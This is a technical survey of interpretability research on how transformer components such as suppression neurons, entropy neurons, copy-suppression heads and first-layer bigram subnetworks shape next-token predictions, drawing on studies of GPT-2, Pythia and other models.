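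Lad and colleagues tested this idea by training linear classifiers to detect from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons. Classifiers that used groups of neurons did better still, so the activations contain complementary information. But a classifier with more inputs usually does better, so this is weak evidence that the model combines the neurons in the same way. Some group classifiers were more accurate than the model itself, though they only had to choose between two answers.

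### Early neurons that write against the current token

Some neurons in the first half of a network also lower the logits of particular tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) looked for token detectors in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron counted as a detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was the current token, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. A detector could have at most five such tokens, usually variants of one word.

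The largest model had 5,351 detectors. One of them, in layer 10, responds to "school", "School", "schools" and similar tokens. Its output raises the logits of "girl", "boy" and "district", and lowers those of the "school" tokens. More than 80% of the detectors write in a direction that lowers the logits of the tokens that activate them. For random output vectors, we would expect about half.

OPT has tied embeddings, so a neuron that writes in the opposite direction to a token's unembedding vector also removes part of the token's original embedding from the residual stream. This should weaken the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token. But Voita and colleagues inferred this effect from the weights and did not ablate the detectors. Direct effects on the logits are also only a rough guide to what such early neurons do.

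### How entropy neurons flatten a prediction

In one GPT-2 medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron that had the 15th largest weights of the model's 98,304 neurons but the lowest variance in its logit profile. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Yet this neuron barely changed the logits directly and had no later layers to act through. The researchers proposed that it acts through the final normalization, and called it an entropy neuron.

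We can see how this works by following the length of the residual stream. Suppose that the stream has norm (length) 4 after we subtract its mean. An entropy neuron adds a vector of norm 3 that is perpendicular to the stream and lies in the effective null space, the directions that W_U almost ignores. The new norm is

√(4² + 3²) = 5

Normalization rescales the stream to the same length as before, so its original content is now 4/5 as large. The neuron's own vector adds almost nothing to the logits, so every logit is multiplied by 0.8, leaving aside the fixed bias from normalization. If two tokens had logits 5 apart, the gap becomes 4. If they were the only two tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of the top one would fall from 0.993 to 0.982.

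The tokens stay in the same order, but the loss changes. It rises by only 0.011 if the top token is correct, but falls from 5.01 to 4.02 if the other token is correct. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 1.1% of the time, compared with the 0.7% error rate implied by the original prediction.

The result depends on what the stream already contains. If the neuron's vector partly cancels a component already in the same null direction, the stream becomes shorter and the prediction more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the second-to-last layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction to the entropy neuron (a cosine similarity of −0.886) and lowers the entropy. In some cases, they also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation made the prediction more confident, which such cancellation might explain.

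### Testing the route through normalization

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation. For each neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, they first measured how much the cosine similarity between m and the unembedding vectors varies across tokens. Six neurons stood out for their very low variance and long output vectors.

They then calculated the fraction of each output vector's norm that lies in the effective null space:

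ρ = |V₀ᵀ m| / |m|

The columns of V₀ are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space. The fraction ρ is 1 if m lies in this space and 0 if m is perpendicular to it. With k = 12 in GPT-2 small, a random vector would have ρ of about 0.125. The six neurons wrote almost exclusively into the null space.

An ablation then separated the two routes by which a neuron can affect the loss. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss on each token. To get the total effect (TE), they let the final normalization recompute its divisor σ from the changed stream. To get the direct effect (DE), they froze σ at its value from the normal run. The share of the effect that depends on normalization is then

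1 − DE / TE

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct and total effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of the total.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in all seven models they examined: GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Normalization accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Most of the effect in Pythia and Gemma is therefore direct, and the simple explanation above fits them less well.

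One cause of the difference may be dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The singular values of W_U were generally lower with dropout, and the gap was largest for the ten or so smallest values. Dropout may therefore help create the null space that entropy neurons use, but the comparison covers only two models.

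### What direct logit attribution misses

Direct logit attribution would make an entropy neuron look unimportant. The method treats the LayerNorm scale σ as a constant, although σ already includes the neuron's contribution to the length of the residual stream. The neuron adds almost nothing directly to each logit, and its main effect appears as smaller contributions from every other component. For the entropy neurons of GPT-2 small, holding σ fixed misses about four-fifths of the effect on the loss.

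A small direct effect on the logits is therefore weak evidence that a last-layer component matters little, unless the component's output also has a small norm compared with the residual stream. If the norm is large, researchers should ablate the component twice, once with σ frozen and once with σ recomputed, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

In the models where Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with a fixed number, a write into the null space cannot rescale the logits. They confirmed that the entropy neurons had become inactive, yet the models still predicted text well. On held-out web text, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.505 with a fixed σ and 2.480 after the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. So entropy neurons are not essential for low average loss, although fine-tuning may have moved some of their function elsewhere.

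A fixed σ may make rare but extreme errors worse. On the Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had a median loss of 1.09 but a mean of 130, because it was extremely overconfident on very few sequences. When Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning text, the mean fell to 2.40. The smaller models did not fail this way, and the result does not show that entropy neurons would have prevented the failure.

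### Entropy neurons on repeated text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in layer 11, seems to limit the damage from confident errors. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly but rose on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity there reduced the loss when a different token followed.

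Such errors are likely in repeated text, because induction heads can make the model very confident that a sequence will continue as it did before. Stolfo and colleagues took sequences of 100 tokens and repeated each one. Clipping neuron 2378 during the second copy reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The reduction was up to 20% on ordinary text that contained repeated six-token sequences.

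The induction heads help activate the neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues switched off one of them, L5H1, by making it attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. But when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that text is repeating, not to the particular token the head copies. Most of this signal probably reaches the neuron through other layers, since L5H1's direct contribution is small.

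Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the two kinds of model have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot account for the difference. But the comparison covers only weights, so the same neuron could still be more active in one model than in the other.

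### Do entropy neurons favour stored knowledge over the context?

If entropy neurons limit confidence in repeated text, they might also affect whether a model repeats a false statement. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can follow the context ("Italy"), use its stored knowledge ("France") or give another answer. They replaced the activation of each selected entropy neuron with its average, then did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons from the last layer for comparison. The table shows how many answers changed to the context's answer.

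| Model | From another answer: entropy neurons | From another answer: random neurons | From stored knowledge: entropy neurons | From stored knowledge: random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. In four of the five models, when an answer had come from neither the context nor stored knowledge, removing these neurons turned it into a copy more often than removing random neurons did. There is much less evidence that entropy neurons protect stored knowledge. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, removing them switched fewer answers from stored knowledge to the context than removing random neurons did.

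The overall effects were also small, with between 0.1% and 1% of all answers changing category, and they depended heavily on the replacement value. In Llama 3 8B, setting the neurons to their median activation changed 0.1% of answers, while setting them to a very high value changed 99.5%.

Rescaling the logits can hardly explain these changes, because the models always chose the most likely token, and rescaling all the logits equally does not change which token that is. The neurons are in the last layer, so they also cannot affect the answer through later layers. In Llama 3 and Mistral, whose final normalization adds no bias, the changed answers must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. In the other three models, rescaling can reorder tokens that are nearly tied, because the bias's contribution to the logits is not rescaled. The experiment therefore provides little evidence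 about the main function of entropy neurons, which is to change confidence.

### Neurons that shift the prediction towards common or rare tokens

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction closer to the unigram distribution, which is how often each token occurs in text overall. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to this distribution. They then looked for last-layer neurons that control the distance directly. Let f(v) be the frequency of token v. The relevant pattern of logit changes is

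v_freq(v) = log f(v) − average of log f over all tokens

Adding this pattern to the logits favours common tokens, and subtracting it favours rare ones. To find neurons that act through it, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss, then measured it again after restoring the logits' original component along v_freq. Restoring this component removed much of the ablation's effect on loss for some neurons, which they named token-frequency neurons. They found such neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, but in GPT-2 small, entropy neurons had a considerably larger effect than token-frequency neurons on the prediction's distance from the unigram distribution.

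Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves predictions towards the unigram distribution by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This can happen if the model already gives common tokens too much probability. Suppose that two tokens have overall frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model predicts them with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Subtracting v_freq once divides the odds of the common token by 4, from 19 to 4.75. Its probability falls to 0.83, which is close to its frequency.

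The same write could make a prediction more confident when a rare token already has the highest logit, because lowering the logits of common tokens increases the rare token's lead. This may be why clipping neuron 417 raised entropy on repeated text, even though the neuron tends to raise entropy on ordinary text.

Later studies selected neurons by their effect on rare tokens instead of by v_freq. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) found that most neurons hardly change the loss on rare tokens when ablated, but a small group has a large effect. Some of these raise the probability of rare tokens and others lower it. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) excluded the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently across analyses.

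## Why suppression forms during training

L10H7 lowers GPT-2 small's average loss, but this does not explain why training produced a head that suppresses copied tokens. McDougall and colleagues offered three explanations, which they called speculative. They also warned that a head may form for one reason and later prove useful for another. For example, L10H7's suppression of related words may have developed only after the head formed.

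### Three explanations

Suppression may form because it curbs overconfidence. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.99. Raising its logit by 1 lowers the loss by only 0.006 if the token is correct, but raises the loss by 0.99 if another token is correct. At a probability of 0.5, the same change lowers the loss by 0.38 or raises it by 0.62, so the possible decrease is much closer in size to the possible increase. A head that weakens very confident predictions would therefore help a model whose confident predictions are wrong too often. If this is why suppressing heads form, the tokens they suppress should have probabilities close to 1 when the heads suppress them.

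Suppression may instead correct naive copying. Most content words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so heads in early layers could lower the loss by raising the logit of every word in the context. This helps on average but fails in cases such as "All's fair in love and", where it raises the logit of "love" and a head in a later layer could correct it. If so, suppressing heads should appear in training alongside the copying heads or soon after them.

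The last explanation is that a head could form to cancel a bias in models with tied embeddings, where the direct path favours repeating the current token. Early in training, such a head should attend mostly to the current position, and there should be little reason for it to form in an untied model.

The overconfidence and copying explanations overlap, because naive copying gives some tokens too much probability. They differ in how likely the suppressed token must be. Overconfidence, as McDougall and colleagues use the term, concerns tokens that are already almost certain, but correcting a copying error can be worthwhile at any probability, such as when a copied token has a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01.

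### L10H7's effect on confidence

To measure a head's direct effect on confidence, McDougall and colleagues subtracted its output from the final logits and recalculated the entropy. Most heads lower the entropy, which makes the prediction more concentrated. L10H7 raises it the most, and two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also stand out for raising it.

McDougall and colleagues then examined calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match the frequency of the predicted events. If tokens with a predicted probability of 0.9 are correct only 80% of the time, the model is overconfident. They plotted the actual frequency against the predicted probability and compared the curve with that of a model that is always completely certain. Their measure is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for complete overconfidence.

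Most heads raise this measure, but L10H7 lowers it, so removing L10H7's direct effect makes GPT-2 small more overconfident. One sentence in the paper's appendix mistakenly describes the model as underconfident after the removal, which contradicts the plotted results and the increase in entropy.

The calibration result is consistent with the overconfidence explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because a head that lowers the logits of highly ranked tokens will usually flatten the predicted distribution, whatever caused the head to form. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on calibration could be incidental.

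Function words do not settle the question either. They are the main exceptions to L10H7's suppression, and all three explanations can account for this:

- Their short unembedding vectors might make the model less confident when it predicts them.
- Seeing "the" once hardly changes the chance of seeing it again, so early heads have no reason to copy it.
- A short vector has a small dot product with itself, so a tied direct path only weakly favours repeating the word.

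The explanation based on confidence is the least convincing, since a model can be very sure of a function word, such as "of" after "in front". Testing an untied model could help distinguish the other two. If function words are not suppressed there either, tying cannot be the reason.

### Pythia models first learn to prefer the wrong name

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, which are copies made at different stages of training. Tigges and colleagues used them to track the heads involved in the name task. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name-copying heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and suppressing heads emerged over the same period, though at varying speeds. This timing is roughly what we would expect if suppression corrects copying, but it does not show whether copying or suppression came first.

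Dahiya and Blondin found clearer evidence of the order by measuring how often each checkpoint gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one. A model that has learned nothing about the task scores about 50%. Early in training, Pythia 160M fell to 31.7%, Pythia 410M to 29.3% and Pythia 1B to 36.3%, before all three rose to nearly 100%. Scores that far below chance mean the models systematically preferred the repeated name.

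The dip also occurred in nine more 160M runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Their lowest scores averaged 27.7% and ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. On sentences that Dahiya and Blondin wrote by hand with more varied wording, Pythia 160M's score fell to a low of 2.9%.

Pythia 160M's general language modelling improved during the dip. Its loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. A model can therefore improve on average while getting worse at a particular task.

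At its low point, Pythia 160M gave the repeated name a higher average probability (2.4%) than the correct name (1.2%). But on almost 99% of the prompts, it ranked some other token above both names.

### Copying heads cause part of the error

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the heads responsible by replacing each head's output in turn. They selected the heads whose replacement raised the correct name's probability and its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated one. This left 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M. They fixed the selection before testing these heads together on new prompts.

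Dahiya and Blondin used control-mean replacement. They averaged each head's output at the last position over many sentences in which no name repeats, then inserted these averages while the model processed sentences with a repeated name. The averaged sentences had the names in both orders, so the average did not favour any particular name. The two sets of sentences shared no names or templates. Replacing a head's output with its output from another sentence would have been a poor test, because that sentence might introduce a new name that competes with the repeated one, which could make the result look better for the wrong reason.

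The replacement raised the logit difference between the correct and repeated names by 0.804 in Pythia 160M, 0.285 in Pythia 410M, 0.381 in Pythia 1B and 0.180 in a separately trained 160M model. Before any replacement, the difference had averaged −0.75, −0.70 and −0.54 in the three official models. The selected heads can therefore explain roughly all of the wrong preference in Pythia 160M but less than half of it in Pythia 410M. This comparison is approximate because the prompts differed.

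As a control, Dahiya and Blondin repeated the replacement with 200 sets of heads that had similar attention patterns and outputs. On this test's prompts, the selected heads in Pythia 160M had an effect of 1.092, while no control set exceeded 0.056. The result for the separately trained model is less certain, because one control set reached 0.316, almost the same as the selected heads' 0.319.

Another test shows that these heads copy a particular name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the heads' values at the first mention of the repeated name with those from a sentence that had a different name there. In Pythia 160M, the logit of the original name fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3.

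### Suppression develops as the models recover

Dahiya and Blondin then took the strongest suppressing head in each finished model and traced it back through training. In Pythia 160M, that head is L8H9. The table shows its attention from the last position to the second mention of the repeated name, and how far its output points along that name's unembedding vector.

| Training step | Tokens seen | Attention to the repeated name | Output's projection on the name |
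|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 4.2 billion | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 300 billion | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head did almost nothing when accuracy was lowest and became active as the model recovered. In the separately trained 160M model, which has more frequent checkpoints, Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to a group of copying heads and a group of suppressing heads. The copying heads were doing measurable harm by step 1,800, but the suppressing heads did not reliably help until step 6,000.

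To test whether the later head could repair the earlier model, they copied its final weights into the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy and left all other weights unchanged. This transplant turned the average logit difference from negative to positive in all three models:

| Model | Before transplant | After transplant | Share of the total improvement recovered | Accuracy after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
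| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 68% | 89% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 41% | 81% |

In every model, transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11% of the improvement from the low point to the end of training, so importing mature weights is not enough by itself. Strengthening the immature head did not work either, as multiplying its output by 16 in Pythia 160M raised the logit difference only to −0.535. The head also had to learn where to attend and what to write.

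The transplanted head accounts for only part of the recovery, because other heads learn to promote the correct name. In Pythia 410M, adding the final weights of eight such heads raised the share recovered from 68% to 88%.

### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin leave open why the models learn to copy before they learn to suppress. A plausible reason is the way the loss changes logits. On average, training raises a token's logit when the model gives it too little probability and lowers it when the model gives it too much. An untrained model gives names in the context too little probability because it has not yet learned that names tend to recur, so training raises their logits. Training would lower them again only after copying has made some of these names too likely, and only in the contexts where it has.

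Experiments on models trained from scratch are consistent with this. In one, Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the sequences, the symbols were all different and the correct answer was the last one. In the rest, the first symbol appeared again at the end and the correct answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on the rarer sequences before learning them. A common copying rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce this dip, though the experiment did not examine which heads were involved.

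The dip does not always appear. Dahiya and Blondin also trained eight-layer models on ordinary text mixed with name-task sentences. When the name-task sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on unfamiliar names fell below chance and then recovered to about 90%. At 30%, the models had already passed chance by the first measurement after training began. Frequent exceptions may let a model learn both rules at almost the same time.

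### Do the Pythia heads work like L10H7?

Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether a predicted name triggers attention in Pythia's suppressing heads, as it does in L10H7. Pythia's heads might instead respond to a signal that the name has occurred twice.

In the Pythia 160M circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced, a group of middle-layer heads passes on information about which name is repeated. The name-copying heads use this information but the suppressing heads do not, which is some indirect evidence against a repetition signal. The transplant also shows that the early model already contains whatever L8H9 needs to find the repeated name. That would include a copied prediction, but it might also include information about repetition.

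The evidence so far shows only that L8H9 and L10H7 have similar effects. A more direct test of whether they share a mechanism would remove the repeated name's unembedding direction from the input that determines where L8H9 attends. If L8H9 then attended much less to the name, its mechanism would also resemble L10H7's.

### A suppressing head that raises confidence

A much simpler model shows that a head can look like a copy suppressor but have a different function. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained transformers with one attention layer and no MLP to sort lists of ten numbers. At each step, the model must copy the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written.

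When a two-head model was trained on ordinary random lists, the heads learned to copy different ranges of numbers. When the numbers in the training lists were closer together and the gaps between them varied less, one head took over the copying. The other head developed negative values along the diagonal of its W_U W_OV W_E table, so it lowered the logit of whatever number it attended to.

The two heads are in the same layer and read the same input, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's output. This rules out the trigger that McDougall and colleagues described in GPT-2. The suppressing head also had the opposite effect on confidence from the one in GPT-2. Replacing its output with the average left accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss and the entropy, so the head had been making correct predictions slightly more confident. A head that lowers several logits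 can do this if it lowers the logits of the wrong numbers more than the logit of the right one.

Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppressing heads calibrate copying in both models. GPT-2 makes many errors and benefits from lower confidence, while the sorting model makes almost none and benefits from higher confidence. This broader description fits both results, but it explains little about why suppression in particular develops, because nearly any useful late head improves calibration in this sense.

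The sorting model suggests another origin for such heads. Its suppressing head first copied numbers over a range that shrank during training, then switched to making small corrections across the whole range. When the gaps varied even less, weight decay reduced the head's weights almost to nothing. The task may therefore have barely needed this head, and suppression may just have been a use for it. A one-layer model with near-perfect accuracy is a poor guide to GPT-2, but it shows that a negative diagonal is not enough to identify a head's purpose.

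### Which explanation fits best

Tying is not necessary for suppression, because suppressing heads form in the untied Pythia models. It may still make suppression stronger. The strongest suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's reproductions of it, which all have tied embeddings. But these models also differ from Pythia in design and training data.

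The timing in two of the Stanford models gives little support to tying as an explanation. A tied direct path favours repetition from the first training step, but when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads that would later suppress, at step 1,500, the logit difference in the name task changed by only about 0.002. The same replacement at the end of training lowered it by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other. This is not decisive, because the name task measures suppression of earlier names, while the direct path favours the current token. McDougall and colleagues proposed checking whether the heads attend to their own position early in training, which would test tying more directly.

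Overconfidence in the narrow sense also fits the Pythia results poorly. Just before the suppressing head became active, the repeated name had an average probability of only 2.4%, far below the level at which more confidence stops lowering the loss. But the name task covers only a small part of what the model was learning, and copied tokens may have been much more likely in other contexts, such as passages of repeated text.

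The best-supported explanation in these settings is that suppression forms to correct naive copying. Copying heads were already causing error when the suppressing heads were almost inactive, and supplying mature suppression early removed much of that error. To test whether copying causes suppression to develop, researchers would have to delay or prevent copying during training and see whether the suppressing heads still form.

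## How the first layer turns the current token into a next-token guess

A suppressing head such as L10H7 acts on a prediction that earlier layers have already written into the residual stream. In GPT-2, something like a prediction appears there almost at once. The blogger nostalgebraist reported this in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens and applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers. The layers' top predictions almost never matched the input token, even after the first layer, although nostalgebraist had expected them to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. Some early predictions were nonsense, but many were simple guesses at the next token. After "an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive".

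### The input token is still there

nostalgebraist first measured the change with the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and each layer's prediction. For the raw embeddings the divergence was in places far above 30, and it fell sharply after the first layer.

KL divergence can fall like this even if the first layer's guess is poor. Applying GPT-2's tied matrix to a raw embedding gives near certainty that the current token will repeat, and KL divergence is large when a confident prediction is wrong. An even guess among all 50,257 tokens is never more than 10.8 nats (15.6 bits) from the final prediction. A first layer that only cancelled the preference for repetition would therefore remove most of the largest divergences.

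Two readers suggested comparing the layers with the input instead. The jump after the first layer was then far smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands. In a text that uses "plasma" twice, the word stayed unusually prominent at its first position. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but only in the last few layers, so it must have kept enough information about the first one to copy it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a model can rely on information that never appears among the logit lens's top tokens. The 2020 observation therefore shows that the input stops dominating the readout, but doesn't show that the model discards it.

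### How good is the guess after one layer?

In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a tuned lens on a 12-layer model ranked the correct next token first for 3.5% of 204,800 tokens when reading the embeddings, 9.0% after the first layer and 39.0% after the last. A tuned lens can supply part of a guess itself, so the rise from 3.5% to 9.0% is better evidence of the first layer's contribution than either number alone. Some of the rise may come from context that the first attention layer adds. But a few predictions need little context, such as "Lincoln" after "Abraham", which is already settled at the first layer.

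Most early guesses are much less specific. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early guesses.

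The lens itself might favour common tokens, because they dominate its training. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained another lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most common early guess. The ordinary logit lens instead shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode those layers.

If the model's top prediction is a common token, the model could be guessing from overall word frequencies or already using the current token. For many current tokens, both methods would rank a comma or "of" first. To tell them apart, we need to compare more of the prediction than just the top token with bigram statistics.

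### Finding the weights that predict bigrams

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for a small set of weights that predicts bigrams when all the other weights in the layers are zero. They left the model's weights frozen and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each one. Every weight i has a trainable number m_i, which gives a mask value between 0 and 1:

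M_i = σ(m_i / T)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and T is a temperature. The model runs with each weight multiplied by its mask value. All the m_i start at zero, so every mask value starts at 0.5. Training divides T by 1.001 at each step, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. If m_i is 0.02, M_i is 0.505 when T is 1. After about 5,000 steps, T is about 150 times lower, and the same m_i gives an M_i of 0.95. At the end, the mask becomes a list of weights to keep.

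Training minimizes

cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model's prediction) + λ × average of M_i

The first term rewards predictions that match the bigram statistics, and the second penalizes keeping weights. A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The mask does not apply to the embedding, unembedding or normalization parameters, so these all stay in place.

Chang and Bergen judged the result by how well the subnetwork's surprisals, its losses on single tokens, correlated with those of the bigram distribution. The table shows the best subnetwork for each model and a much sparser one that they used for most later tests.

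| Model | Correlation, full model | Correlation, best subnetwork | Correlation, sparse subnetwork | Weights in sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2M (8.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4M (0.17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9M (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7M (0.10%) |

The correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, regardless of model size. The subnetwork of GPT-2 large continued "This is a sentence" with "that the best way to be the best to the same time". Each word plausibly follows the one before, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

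These counts and percentages leave out the two embedding matrices. In Pythia 1B, the matrices hold about 206 million numbers, so the 1.4 million selected weights connect two large tables that already contain a lot of information about each token. A high correlation is also a looser standard than a matching distribution, because it is computed only on the tokens that occurred and would stay the same if every surprisal doubled.

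### The subnetworks are mostly in MLP0

MLP0 held more of the selected weights than any other part of the model. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, MLPs contained 82.1% of the subnetwork and attention layers 17.9%. Within attention, more of the selected weights were in the matrices that determine what a head writes (11.6% of the subnetwork) than in those that determine where it attends (6.3%). We would expect this, since a bigram prediction depends only on the current token.

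The subnetworks also persist after the early stage of training in which the whole model predicts much like a bigram table. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched bigrams most closely at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did.

After that, reaching the same correlation took more weights. Chang and Bergen estimated that 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. They suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for more complex predictions.

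### Measuring a turn from input to output

Chang and Bergen next recorded the residual stream after each layer for 128,000 tokens, in both the complete model and the subnetwork. For each layer, they fitted one matrix that maps the stream back to the input embeddings and another that maps it to the final vectors before the unembedding. They then measured how much each matrix rotates the vectors.

The measure uses the matrix's eigenvalues, which are complex numbers that come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. The size of an eigenvalue describes stretching, and its angle describes rotation. For example, a matrix that turns a plane by 90 degrees has eigenvalues i and −i, with an angle of 90 degrees. A matrix that only doubles every vector has an angle of zero. The measure takes the median angle over all the eigenvalues, which gives a single angle for each layer.

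| GPT-2 large | Rotation to the input | Rotation to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.0° | 70.5° |
| After the first layer | 56.2° | 46.3° |

By this measure, the first layer moves the stream sharply away from the input and about a third of the way to the output. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this shift. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the rotation to the input rose from 0 to 47.0 degrees and the rotation to the output fell from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model showed a much smaller shift.

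The subnetworks reproduce most of the jump while predicting from the current token, so the jump is probably not mainly caused by the first layer bringing in context. One reader of the 2020 post had suggested that explanation.

The angles measure similarity only loosely. For example, the matrix that sends (x, y) to (x + 5y, y) has no rotation by this definition, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) by 79 degrees. The fall in rotation to the output is also ambiguous. Anything large that the first layer writes stays in the stream unless later layers cancel it, so the first layer's output could resemble the final vector partly because it is still part of that vector, whether or not it contains a guess.

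### Removing the subnetworks

To test whether the full model depends on these weights, Chang and Bergen set the subnetwork's weights to zero and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of web text. The loss rose dramatically, and the models just repeated a single common token. Deleting a random set of weights, matched to the subnetwork's size in each part of the model, had almost no effect.

They also trained masks to reproduce the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. Deleting one of these "optimal" subnetworks did about as much damage as deleting a bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less, even though the optimal ones were slightly larger. The two kinds also shared many weights. In Pythia 1B, 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork was in the optimal one, 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance. In the other models, the overlap was 3.8 to 12.7 times chance.

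The overlap makes it unlikely that the masks choose weights arbitrarily. Some overlap is expected, though, because two masks that perform nearly the same function should choose some of the same weights, and the sparsest optimal subnetworks made predictions closer to a bigram model's than to those of the model they were meant to imitate.

The ablation shows that the selected weights are important, but it doesn't show that bigram prediction is the reason. Belrose and colleagues deleted each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn and found that only the first was crucial. Damage to the first layer could remove a guess at the next token, but it could also leave later layers unable to identify the current one. The random control also did not match the sizes of the selected weights. If the masks tend to select large weights, removing a random set of mostly small ones will do less harm.

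### The same search works in untrained layers

A mask keeps or removes each weight, so masking alone might produce a bigram predictor from untrained weights. Chang and Bergen tested this with λ set to zero, which lets the mask keep any number of weights. The table gives the correlations with bigram surprisal.

| What connects the embedding to the unembedding | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small replication |
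|---|---|---|---|
| Masked layers of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Masked random layers, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Masked random layers, random embeddings | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| A learned linear map, trained embeddings | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Nothing, trained embeddings | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

Random layers worked about as well as trained ones when the embedding and unembedding matrices were trained. Finding a bigram subnetwork in a trained model is therefore not enough to show that its layers have learned bigrams. The concentration in MLP0 is also weak evidence, because it occurred in the randomly initialized model too. Chang and Bergen suggest that this concentration may result from the transformer's design and the training loss, perhaps because gradients are larger in early layers.

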